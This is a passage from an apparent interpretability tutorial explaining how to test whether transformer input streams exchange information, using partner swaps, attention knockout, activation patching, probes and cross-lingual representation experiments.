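The choice of $b'$ determines how much we can learn from a positive result. In the example of the chair with a cracked leg that only the side view shows, $b'$ could be the same side view with the crack painted out. Any change in the front view's activations then shows that information about the crack, or about something that depends on it, reached them. Using a photograph of a bicycle as $b'$ makes the test more sensitive because it differs from $b$ in almost everything, but a positive result doesn't identify which information reached the front view. Random pixels or random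 tokens make a still larger change and are useful mainly for checking that the route works at all.

Experiments that replace an input with noise should also try other replacements, because a network may work differently when it receives noise. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that the final token normally takes an object's identity directly from the image tokens. But when they replaced the image with noise and inserted text activations from a run with the real image, the model could name the object from the text tokens alone.

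After the swap, only A's activations can show whether the two streams exchange information. Replacing the side view of the chair with a bicycle changes B's own activations, so the cosine between the streams falls even in separate runs, where no exchange is possible.

Dilution can still affect the result of the swap. The share $\beta$ depends on B's keys, so $b$ and $b'$ may take different amounts of attention away from A's tokens. This difference counts as exchange under the definition, but it carries only one number per head and token in each layer. Zeroing B's values in both runs of the swap shows how much of the effect arises this way.

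Of the five tests, the partner swap is the best to run first. It only requires reading the network's activations, not changing them, and apart from the noise, every input is one the network could really receive. A null result applies only to the pairs tested, unless the mask blocks the route between the inputs, in which case no pair can produce an effect. A positive result does not show where in the network the transfer happened.

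### Blocking attention between the streams

Attention knockout can locate the transfer. For a chosen set of layers $W$, the experimenter changes the mask in every attention head:

$$M^{(\ell)}_{ij}\leftarrow-\infty\qquad\text{for all } i\in A,\; j\in B,\;\ell\in W.$$

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this method on language models completing sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in nine neighbouring layers at a time, out of GPT-2's 48. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%. The last token therefore received information from the other words first and from the subject later.

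They blocked several neighbouring layers together, which is usually necessary because A's tokens may pick up the same information in layer 9 or 11 if only layer 10 is blocked. Two sweeps are helpful. The first blocks every layer from $\ell$ onwards, so A receives only information that crosses before $\ell$. The second blocks every layer before $\ell$, so A receives only information that crosses at $\ell$ or later.

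Similarity that arose from shared weights and related content survives a complete knockout of the links between A and B, but an exchange effect does not. To measure exchange, it is better to run the partner swap with the route open and again with it blocked, and compare the two exchange effects, than to compare A's activations with and without the knockout. After a knockout, the remaining attention weights rescale to sum to 1, which reverses the dilution and changes A's activations even if no content had crossed. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how language models choose between described options, also blocks links of other kinds in the same layers, because any knockout disturbs the computation. If those knockouts do equal damage, the damage is not specific to the links between A and B.

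Information can also bypass the blocked links through a third set of tokens, often a shared instruction or question. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) represents a mask as a graph, which makes these indirect routes easier to trace. Huynh and colleagues found that much of the harm from irrelevant images came through the text tokens, a route that a mask between images does not block. To isolate A from B, the experimenter has to block either A's attention to every token that can draw on B or those tokens' attention to B. The block must also cover enough layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studies a small model trained on a symbolic reasoning task and blocks attention in the model's last two layers together to prevent this kind of leakage.

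A harder problem is that a network may replace the blocked route with one it doesn't normally use. For example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary", and a few attention heads normally copy the name to the answer. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed those heads, the contribution of a set of backup heads rose to 1.68, against 0.39 for all the other remaining heads. Salazar and colleagues saw whole routes take over from each other. Blocking the final token's attention to the image hardly changed accuracy, even on tasks where the model normally uses that route.

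If a knockout leaves the model's answers unchanged, the blocked route was not necessary, but the model may still use it in ordinary runs. It helps to measure stream A's activations as well as the final answer, because a backup route that bypasses A can keep the answer unchanged without restoring B's information to A.

### Overwriting B's activations

Activation patching changes stream B partway through the network. The experimenter first runs $(a,b')$ and records B's activations at layer $\ell$. In a second run, on $(a,b)$, the experimenter overwrites B's activations at layer $\ell$ with the recorded ones, lets the network finish, and observes A's activations at the last layer. With $d$ for the distance between two sets of activations, a natural score is

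$$R^{(\ell)}=1-\frac{d\!\left(h_A^{\text{patched}},\,h_A(a,b')\right)}{d\!\left(h_A(a,b),\,h_A(a,b')\right)}.$$

The score is 0 if the patch leaves A unchanged and 1 if it makes A exactly what it would have been with $b'$. Salazar and colleagues use a corresponding score for outputs, which measures how far a patch moves the probability of the other image's answer towards its value in an ordinary run with that image.

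Suppose the sequence contains only A and B. Patching the input vectors, before the first layer, is the same as a partner swap, so the score is 1. Patching after the last layer in which A draws on B gives a score of 0, because A's stream already contains whatever it took from $b$ and the new activations can no longer affect it. The transfer takes place in the layers where the score falls from 1 to 0. If A and B exchange no information, the denominator is about the size of rounding error and the score is meaningless, so researchers should also report the distances themselves.

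Patching can create activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Let the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$. Both original points are in the disc, but the new one is outside it, at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the origin. This is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. However, it can also activate a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs but still produces the answer the researcher expected.

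In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers would notice when an intervention worked through a misleading pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions depended on them. In a task that required the model to choose "he" or "she", the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour identified the misleading interventions worse than guessing did in all four models, even though an unusually large distance is the obvious warning sign. A test that restricted later neurons to their normal ranges worked much better, except when the planted pathway kept each neuron within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

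Patching can still be informative. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The share was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but they had optimised that intervention to produce the desired answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information. Overwriting a whole stream with recorded activations is much less artificial.

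With two streams, overwriting B at layer $\ell$ creates an unnatural mixture only if A, or a third set of tokens, already contains information about $b$, or if the experimenter overwrites only part of B. If no information from B reached A before layer $\ell$, then A's activations at that layer are the same with $b$ and $b'$, so overwriting all of B produces exactly the state of an ordinary run on $(a,b')$. When a partial patch changes A but the partner swap does not, the patch probably created the effect.

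### Decoding B's private detail from A

In the remaining test, the experimenter trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a private detail of B from A's activations alone. If A and B exchanged no information, the probe cannot beat chance on new examples, because A's activations depend only on $a$ and the detail cannot be predicted from $a$.

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested whether a word's vector carries information about other words in the same sentence. They generated sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained probes on 4,000 of them to determine, for example, whether the subject was singular or plural from the vector of a different word. They used past-tense verbs, which have the same form in both cases, so the verb did not reveal the subject's number. In GPT, which has a causal mask, the probes were at chance on the word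 before the subject and nearly perfect on the words after it. In BERT, where every word can attend to every other, number was easy to decode throughout the sentence, but probes for the subject's gender reached only about 75% accuracy on the other words, so being able to attend to a word does not transfer all of its features equally well.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, points out that a probe may detect a feature that merely correlates with the detail. A probe may also be powerful enough to learn the task itself, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels for comparison. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, is large only if the probe's success depends on the activations rather than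 on its capacity to memorise. With two inputs, the experimenter can go further and use a detail whose value is assigned at random.

### A random digit, step by step

Attach a random digit to input B and try to decode it from stream A. The experiment might run as follows.

1. Collect 500 pairs of inputs. For each pair, make ten versions of B that differ only in a digit from 0 to 9, for example a final line "Code: 7" in a text or a numeral in the corner of a photograph. Every digit must occupy the same number of tokens, or A's position numbers will give it away.
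2. Run all 5,000 combinations in three conditions: A in a separate run, A in a joint run behind B, and A in the same joint run with every chain of attention from B to A blocked in all layers.
3. Record A's activations at each layer.
4. For each condition and layer, train a new probe on 400 of the pairs and test it on the other 100, so that no A appears in both groups. A new probe is necessary because a knockout may change the form in which A's activations encode the digit.

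In separate runs, the probe's accuracy should be exactly 10%, which is chance. The ten versions of a pair have identical A activations, so the probe must give the same answer for all ten, and that answer is right for only one of them. Rounding can make the activations differ slightly, and these differences could reveal the digit if, for example, all the runs with a 3 shared one batch size, so the order of the runs should be random. If accuracy in separate runs is clearly above 10%, the experiment has a flaw.

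In joint runs, accuracy rises above 10% if the digit, or something that depends on it, reaches stream A in a form that the probe can detect. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error at chance is about one percentage point, so 11% could easily be luck but 20% could not. The first layer where accuracy is clearly above 10% is the earliest at which the digit is known to have arrived. With the knockout in place, accuracy should return to 10%. If it doesn't, the experimenter has missed a route. If the probe can still read the digit when only the direct links from A to B are blocked, the digit travelled through other tokens, such as an instruction placed between the two inputs.

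A result of 10% in joint runs is harder to interpret, because the network may be able to move the digit but not do so when it is irrelevant. Two checks help. First, the probe should decode the digit from B's own activations, which confirms that the network encodes it. Second, if A contains a question such as "What is the code?" and the model answers correctly, the digit should be readable in A's stream, at least at the token that produces the answer. If both checks succeed and the probe's accuracy on A's stream stays at chance for ordinary inputs, the network probably does not move the digit into A's stream for those inputs, or the signal is too weak for the probe to detect.

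The accuracy also gives a lower limit on the amount of information that crossed. For ten equally likely digits and a test accuracy of $p$, Fano's inequality states that

$$I\;\ge\;\log_2 10-H(p)-(1-p)\log_2 9,$$

where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The right-hand side is 0 bits at 10% accuracy, 0.74 bits at 50% and about 2.5 bits at 90%, out of the 3.3 bits that a random digit contains. No similarity score can provide such a figure.

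### Information that the network carries but does not use

Decoding the digit from stream A proves that the streams exchanged information, but not that the network uses A's copy. Several experiments have found large differences between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black shapes. By the middle layers, a probe could decode the count from the network's summary token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with its counterpart from an image with a different count changed the answer only when done in the final layers. The count was hard to decode from the shapes' own tokens in the middle layers, yet replacing those tokens there could change the answer.

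Language models show similar gaps between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tested one model on 28 base conversations. A probe decoded the expertise of the model's conversation partner best at layer 8, but changing the representation there had no effect, and changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where the model had chosen the wrong answer, and a probe on the final layer still found the right one 73.9% of the time. The size of the gap also varies between models. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) overwrote activations that encode a practical constraint on a decision. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the model's preference by 6.4 nats (a logarithmic unit) towards the option that respects the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was −0.07 nats,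 well within the noise, although a probe could decode the constraint with 88% accuracy.

In the digit experiment, a version of activation patching can test whether the model uses the copy of the digit in stream A. The experimenter runs A with a B that contains a 7, but overwrites A's activations at one layer with those from a run in which the digit was 3. If the model answers 3 when asked for the code, it uses the copy in stream A. If it answers 7, it probably takes the digit directly from B and does not use A's copy at that layer.

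Similar streams need not be equally useful either. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 781 million parameters in which each token has four parallel residual streams instead of one. All four carry the same input, so the experiment does not test several inputs processed with the same weights, but it does show how little can be inferred about a stream's use from a similarity score. The researchers set two of the four streams to zero, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and then restored one of the two. Streams 1 and 3 had relatively high CKA, but restoring stream 3 undid 82.4% of the change on average, while restoring stream 1 undid only 66.6%. The figures for streams 0 and 2 were closer together, at 80.6% and 74.8%. Setting a stream to zero is an unnatural intervention, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

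### Result patterns and the conclusions they permit

The tests are most informative together, because one test can often check another's weakness. "Rounding floor" below means the distance between two runs on identical inputs.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The streams are similar in separate runs | Shared weights and related content are enough to produce the similarity. Exchange in joint runs remains possible. |
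| A's activations are the same alone and with B, to within the rounding floor | B had no measurable effect on A for these inputs. |
| A's activations change when B is added, but not when another B of equal length replaces it | B's presence affects A, for example by diluting attention. There is no sign that content specific to B crossed. |
| A's activations change when an unrelated input replaces B, but not when one detail of B changes | Exchange occurs, but there is no sign that this detail crosses. |
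| The digit is readable from A in separate runs | The experiment has a flaw, such as digits of different token lengths. |
| The digit is readable in joint runs and at 10% when all chains of attention are blocked | The digit reaches A through attention. |
| The digit is still readable when only the direct links from A to B are blocked | It travels by another route, probably through other tokens. |
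| The digit is at 10% in joint runs, although it is readable from B and from an A that asks for it | It probably does not cross in ordinary use, or crosses too weakly for this probe. |
| A knockout removes the digit from A, but the model's answer stays the same | The model does not need A's copy. It may still use that copy when the route is open. |
| Overwriting part of stream B changes A, but replacing input B does not | The intervention probably created the effect, so it is not evidence of exchange in ordinary runs. |
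| The digit is readable from A, and changing it there changes the answer | Exchange occurs and the model can use what crossed. Showing that it combines the inputs non-additively takes a further test, which varies both inputs. |

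## Translations run separately through one language model

A multilingual language model can process an English sentence in one run and its Chinese translation in another. The exchange effect between the two sentences is then zero, but the model's activations for them are often similar.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured this similarity with 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They ran each sentence through four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the activations at the last token. The raw cosines were high, but any two inputs have some similarity, so they subtracted the average cosine of sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations scored above this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

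### Feature overlap

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compare translations in finer detail by training an auxiliary network to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Many of these components, which they call features, respond to something recognisable, such as the idea of smallness. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

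The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). If $F_{\text{en}}$ and $F_{\text{fr}}$ are the sets of features that an English text and its French translation activate, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|F_{\text{en}}\cap F_{\text{fr}}|}{|F_{\text{en}}\cup F_{\text{fr}}|}.$$

If each text activates 100 features and 40 of them are the same, the IoU is 40/160, or 0.25.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of preliminary results, noticed that the IoU of translations rises with text length. This could happen even if the active features were unrelated to meaning. If every feature has the same probability $p$ of being active in a text, regardless of meaning, the expected IoU of two unrelated texts is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.03 for $p=0.05$ and 0.11 for $p=0.2$. If the count pools all the tokens of a text, a longer text gives each feature more chances to become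 active, so $p$ and the IoU both rise.

Jermyn and Gurnee considered an explanation of this kind, in which the score mostly reflects spurious activations, or features unrelated to meaning, such as ones for position in the text. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation as it processes the text, one increasingly common to both languages. To decide between these explanations, they computed the IoU separately for the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so spurious activations should give both the same score. The last sentences had a higher IoU than the first when the paragraphs matched, and a lower one when the paragraphs were unrelated.

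The result for unrelated paragraphs is more persuasive, because features that simply accumulate over a text would have raised that overlap too. The overlap between translations can also grow without any contact between the languages, because each run draws on all the earlier sentences in its own language through attention. By the last sentence, each run has collected more of the content that the French and English paragraphs share.

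### What shared weights contribute

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why one model represents two languages alike. They trained small eight-layer models to fill in masked words in English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese), without pairing sentences with their translations. They then fine-tuned each model on a task in English and tested it on the same task in the other language. A model can do well on this test only if its activations for the other language resemble those for English closely enough for the English-trained task layer to use them.

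The researchers removed one possible cause at a time. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and parsing grammar. The table gives the change in score, in points, averaged over the three language pairs.

| Change to the model or its data | Inference | Names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English from Wikipedia, the other language from the web | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
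| No vocabulary in common | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Separate weights in layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate weights in layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
| Separate word vectors and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

Removing words that look the same in several languages, such as "DNA" and "Paris", reduced transfer only slightly, although many researchers had expected these words to link the languages. Giving each language its own weights in six of the eight layers nearly eliminated transfer. When each language also had its own word vectors, accuracy on Chinese inference fell to 34.4%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Wu, Conneau and colleagues concluded that sharing parameters was the most important factor.

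For a task layer trained on English activations to transfer to French, the French activations must have the same coordinates as well as the same geometry. Because the ablations measure transfer, they can't show whether separate weights produce a different geometry or just different coordinates.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that sharing a model gives the languages common coordinates. Wu, Conneau and colleagues trained a separate model for each language and found that a single rotation aligned the representations of two models fairly well. The CKA between separate models was only slightly lower than the CKA between two languages in one bilingual model, and this gap was smallest for distant languages. They hypothesized that the languages get similarly shaped representations even without joint training, and that a joint model saves capacity by overlaying them.

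### Models that learned one language each

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to current language models. It used models for nine languages, each trained on a single language, with no shared weights, vocabulary or training text. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training texts. On translated sentences, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. For five larger models from different research groups, the corresponding values were 0.71 and 0.18.

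The researchers then used about 4,000 sentence pairs to fit a rotation $W$ from one model's activations $X$ to another's $Y$:

$$W^{\star}=\arg\min_{W^{\top}W=I}\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2.$$

The constraint $W^{\top}W=I$ allows $W$ to turn or mirror the whole collection, but not to stretch it or move sentences relative to each other. To test the result, they took held-out sentences and looked for each one's translation by highest cosine. The last layer gave these averages over all the language pairs:

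| | CKA | Translation found |
|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.713 | 0.2% |
| After rotation | 0.713 | 88.7% |

CKA ignores rotations, so it could not detect the change that made the activations comparable. More flexible maps brought the activations closer to their targets on average but found fewer translations (about 81%), probably because they distorted the angles that cosine similarity depends on.

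Related content and similar training produce most of the common geometry across languages, as they do across text encoders, and shared weights supply the common coordinates. Shared weights may also make the geometry slightly more similar, judging by the small CKA advantage of the bilingual models in 2019.

"Related content" has to include more than shared meaning. All the language pairs used translations of the same sentences, but the CKA was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Of the factors that Zhou and colleagues tested, difference in syntax best predicted low similarity. A translation keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, and models seem to represent both.

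### Moving a concept between runs

Similar activations might be by-products that the model does not use in the same way in each language. Activation patching tests this. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) developed a version for concepts in different languages, using Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

1. Write a source prompt with five example translations from German to Italian, followed by the German word for "book". Run the model and record the activations at the last token of that word in every layer.
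2. Write a target prompt with five example translations from French to Chinese, followed by the French word for "lemon". Left alone, the model continues with the Chinese word for "lemon".
3. Run the target prompt, but from some layer $j$ onwards overwrite the activations at the last token of the French word with the recorded German ones.
4. Let the run finish and compare the probabilities of the possible answers.

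The model now gives a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", as long as the overwriting starts no later than about layer 15. That word is not the correct answer to either prompt. The concept came from the German–Italian run, and the instruction to write Chinese came from the French–Chinese run.

The limit is at layer 15 because, by layer 16, the token that produces the answer has already collected the concept from the French word through attention. Dumas and colleagues confirmed the timing by overwriting the answer-producing token itself, one layer at a time. When they overwrote it at any layer up to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Overwriting it around layers 12 to 16 produced *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and overwriting it at later layers produced *libro*, Italian for "book". The output language therefore reaches this token before the concept does.

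These results are compatible with two accounts. The model might represent a concept independently of language, or it might represent "book in German" as a unit and have a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues distinguished them by averaging. If a word's activations are the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$, then the average over $k$ languages is

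$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}.$$

One study averaged the activations for "book" over five source prompts with different language pairs and patched in the result. If concept and language are inseparable, the model should be unable to translate this average. Instead, the probability of the Chinese word for "book" went up compared with a patch from one language pair. Averaging over different prompts with the same language pair did not raise it. The concept therefore survives averaging across languages intact, while the language parts blur. Six other models also did better with the average across languages.

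Some of the gain may have come from the Chinese word itself, because a source prompt in the average had Chinese as its input language and the target prompt asked for Chinese output. This weakens the evidence a little. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average, which still left dozens of language pairs for most targets. They also counted whole words instead of first tokens, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token.

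Körner and colleagues applied the method to 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B from different points in its training. In one example, the target prompt asks for a French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt", and the patch carries the concept of a mill from other languages. If the patch succeeds, the model outputs *moulin*, the French word for "mill". From early in training, the patched model produced the intended word about as often as an unpatched model translating the word normally, or more often, for most language pairs. Patches taken from English alone worked best at first when the output was English, but patches averaged across languages were not far behind. There was no long initial period in which the concepts worked only within one language.

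They also checked the answers by hand. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch the model translated it as the fruit, and with the average it gave "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Most languages have different words for the two meanings, so averaging removes the ambiguity. The patch also stopped the model from copying *tour* into English instead of translating it as "tower". Some of the higher accuracy after averaging therefore comes from choosing a different meaning or not copying the word, rather than from better translation.

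The patch also doesn't completely erase the original word. Körner and colleagues took the concept from a prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt. This should have been easy, but it worked no better than ordinary translation and sometimes worse. They suspect that some information from the target prompt remains. This is plausible because the patch replaces only one token's activations, and only from a middle layer onwards. By then, other tokens' activations may already contain information about the original word.

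### The transfer was the experimenter's

The German and French runs are not connected, so the model cannot pass concepts between them. A researcher copies the concept of a book from one run to the other.

A successful patch shows that the later layers of the French run can use what the German run computed, so the two runs encode information in an interchangeable format. This is much stronger evidence of a shared format than a high cosine similarity, which could come from parts of the activations that the model never uses. But a shared format does not imply that the runs exchange information without the patch.

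In the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, the network makes one transfer itself. Inside the target run, attention carries the concept from the French word's position to the token that produces the answer. This transfer stays within a single stream, and it also happens in an ordinary run, where the concept carried is "lemon" instead of "book".

Zhou and colleagues show most clearly that patching can succeed where exchange is impossible, because they patched between models with no weights in common. They ran the English model on sentences such as "The capital of France is" and recorded the activations at the country's name. They then rotated these activations with the $W$ fitted earlier and inserted them into another model as it processed a prompt about a different country in that model's language. They counted the patch as a success if it raised the probability of the capital of the country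 in the English prompt.

| Source of the inserted activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The receiving model itself | 76–98% |
| The English model, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vectors with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |
| The English model, not rotated | below 50% |

The ranges cover five receiving languages, and German has the highest figures. The measure is lenient because any rise in the right capital's probability counts as a success, even if the model's answer stays the same, and random vectors produce such a rise half the time. The researchers also chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. The lowest figure, 66%, is therefore only a modest success. Still, they derived the rotation from whole news-like sentences and did not adjust it for capitals, so the two models must encode countries in a partly interchangeable way.

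### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues propose that a language model maps different kinds of input, including languages, arithmetic and program code, into one space where inputs with similar meanings are close together. They call this the semantic hub hypothesis, after a theory in neuroscience in which a hub in the brain integrates information from the senses.

They also propose that activations in this space are closest to words in the model's dominant language. They tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to activations from a middle layer to show which word they are closest to. When Llama-3, whose training data were mostly English, processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, the middle-layer activations for English text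 were closer to Chinese words.

An English word that appears in the middle of a Chinese run comes from training, through the weights, since the run had no English input. A model can also form a common space without a dominant language. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clear intermediate language, but its activations for translations were still more similar than the baseline. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained on different mixtures of languages, and these models also formed shared representations without English or any other dominant language.

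Similarity could also come from matching words. This is unlikely with English and Chinese, but the study also paired English sentences with their formal notation, which shares words with them. "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and its notation both contain "Eleanor", "Evelyn" and "cake". The researchers therefore swapped the two names in the notation, which keeps the words but changes the meaning. In most of the models, the correct notation was still closer to the sentence than the swapped version was. This baseline is much stricter than shuffling pairs at random.

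The interventions test whether the model uses the common space. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran Llama-3 on "Good" and on "Bad", subtracted the middle-layer activations for "Bad" from those for "Good", and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese text. This made the continuations more positive, and reversing the subtraction made them more negative. English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text, and sometimes better, mostly with little loss of fluency.

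A simpler method would have been to subtract the two words' output vectors, which the last step of the network uses to score words. But these vectors are often arranged similarly across languages, so *Good* minus *Bad* might resemble *Bueno* minus *Malo* in the output vectors alone, and a success would then be weak evidence about the middle layers. Taking the difference from the middle layers makes it less likely that this similarity explains a success, but doesn't rule it out, because a residual stream still contains the word's starting vector.

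An experiment with arithmetic is harder to explain by matching vocabularies. The model should continue a sum such as "4=1+" with 3. The researchers added a difference between activations for English number words, chosen to make the model write 2 instead. In over 90% of cases at the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then "+1", which made the sum correct.

Here too, the researcher supplies the English contribution. The word "hub" suggests a place where inputs meet, but each run in these experiments has only one input, plus whatever the researcher adds. A common space might well make it easier for a model to combine an English document with a Chinese question in a joint run, but finding out whether it does would require a partner swap or a similar test with both texts present.

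### More similarity without more interchangeability

If similar activations reliably indicated an interchangeable code, a method that increased the similarity should also make swaps less disruptive. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model worked through school mathematics problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, between 60 and 202 per model.

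For each layer, they trained two dictionaries of features on the same recorded activations. One is an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct an activation vector from 128 of roughly 8,000 to 12,000 features. The other is their new geometry-invariant sparse autoencoder (GI-SAE), which adds a contrastive objective that rewards similar features for all activations from the same problem, in any language.

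To test interchangeability, they took the features that were active in both languages and replaced their values in one language's run with the values from the other's. They left everything else in the activation vector as it was, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Then they measured how far the model's prediction of the next token moved, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score subtracts the disruption from swaps within one language and divides by the number of features swapped:

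$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cross}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{same}}}{\text{number of shared features}}.$$

A lower score means that the features are more interchangeable.

| Model | Average change in CKA with GI-SAE | Layers with a better swap score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |

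CKA rose almost everywhere, but the swap score improved in only 39 of 78 layers. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, but its swap score got worse in most layers. In Gemma, the ordinary dictionary already shared around 90% of its active features between languages, and the new dictionary made swaps more disruptive in every layer. The method worked most reliably where the ordinary dictionary had a moderate overlap of 15–60%.

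The two conditions used the same language models and differed only in the dictionary. A higher CKA here therefore means that the contrastive objective trained the dictionary to describe the languages more alike, not that a model began to represent them more alike. In half the layers, this description was no better at predicting what the model can exchange without disruption. A count of common features can therefore mislead when it comes from a tool trained to find them.

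The score also depends on dividing by the number of features. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the share of common features rose from 16.6% to 40.7%, or from about 21 features to 52. Disruption per feature fell from 0.0170 to 0.0109, which counts as an improvement, but total disruption (disruption per feature times the number of features) rose from about 0.36 to 0.57. Whether the layer became more interchangeable therefore depends on whether one considers the average feature or the whole swap, which makes even the Qwen models' perfect record less clear.

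Two controls suggest that the swaps carry something specific to the problem. In 25 of 28 comparisons, swapping in values from a different problem, or shuffling the right values among the features, was more disruptive than swapping in values from the same problem in another language. However, Bogdanov and Huang found that the most consistently shared features mostly mark the end of a sentence, the phrase that introduces the answer, or the start of a reasoning step. They also found that the strongest of these features are concentrated near where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

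## Inputs that share a batch or a generation step

The translations in these experiments went through the model in separate runs. In ordinary use, computers often process many unrelated inputs together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. Engineers usually assume that inputs in a batch don't affect each other. This is true of a standard transformer, apart from rounding, but it depends on which operations the network contains, and it is false for some other networks.

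### Which operations mix which axis

Dong and colleagues, who developed the cross-batch block mentioned earlier, treat the activations at one layer as a three-dimensional array with shape $B\times S\times D$. $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch, $S$ is the number of tokens in each sequence, and $D$ is the width, or the length of each token's vector. Two sentences of ten tokens each, with vectors of 512 entries, give a $2\times10\times512$ array. One sequence can affect another only through an operation that combines numbers along the first axis.

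| Operation | What it combines | Mixes batch members? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward step | The $D$ entries of one token | No |
| Layer normalisation | The $D$ entries of one token | No |
| Attention | Tokens of one sequence | No |
| Batch normalisation, in training | One feature across all samples | Yes |

The two kinds of normalisation use the same formula,

$$y=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

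which subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation (the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero). Layer normalisation computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the entries of a single token's vector. Batch normalisation computes them for each feature from all the samples in the batch, and in an image network also from all the positions in each image.

A standard transformer uses layer normalisation, so each operation computes a sequence's new activations only from that sequence's old ones. This holds through any number of layers, so processing a batch of 32 sequences is equivalent to running the model on each one separately. If two sequences in the batch have similar activations, the similarity comes from shared weights and related content.

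### A two-sample example

Suppose one feature has the value 1 for input A and 3 for input B, and a network applies batch normalisation across the two inputs. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so A's normalised value is −1 and B's is 1. If B is replaced with an input whose value is −1, the mean falls to 0, the standard deviation is still 1, and A's normalised value becomes 1. A's activation has changed sign even though A and the weights are the same.

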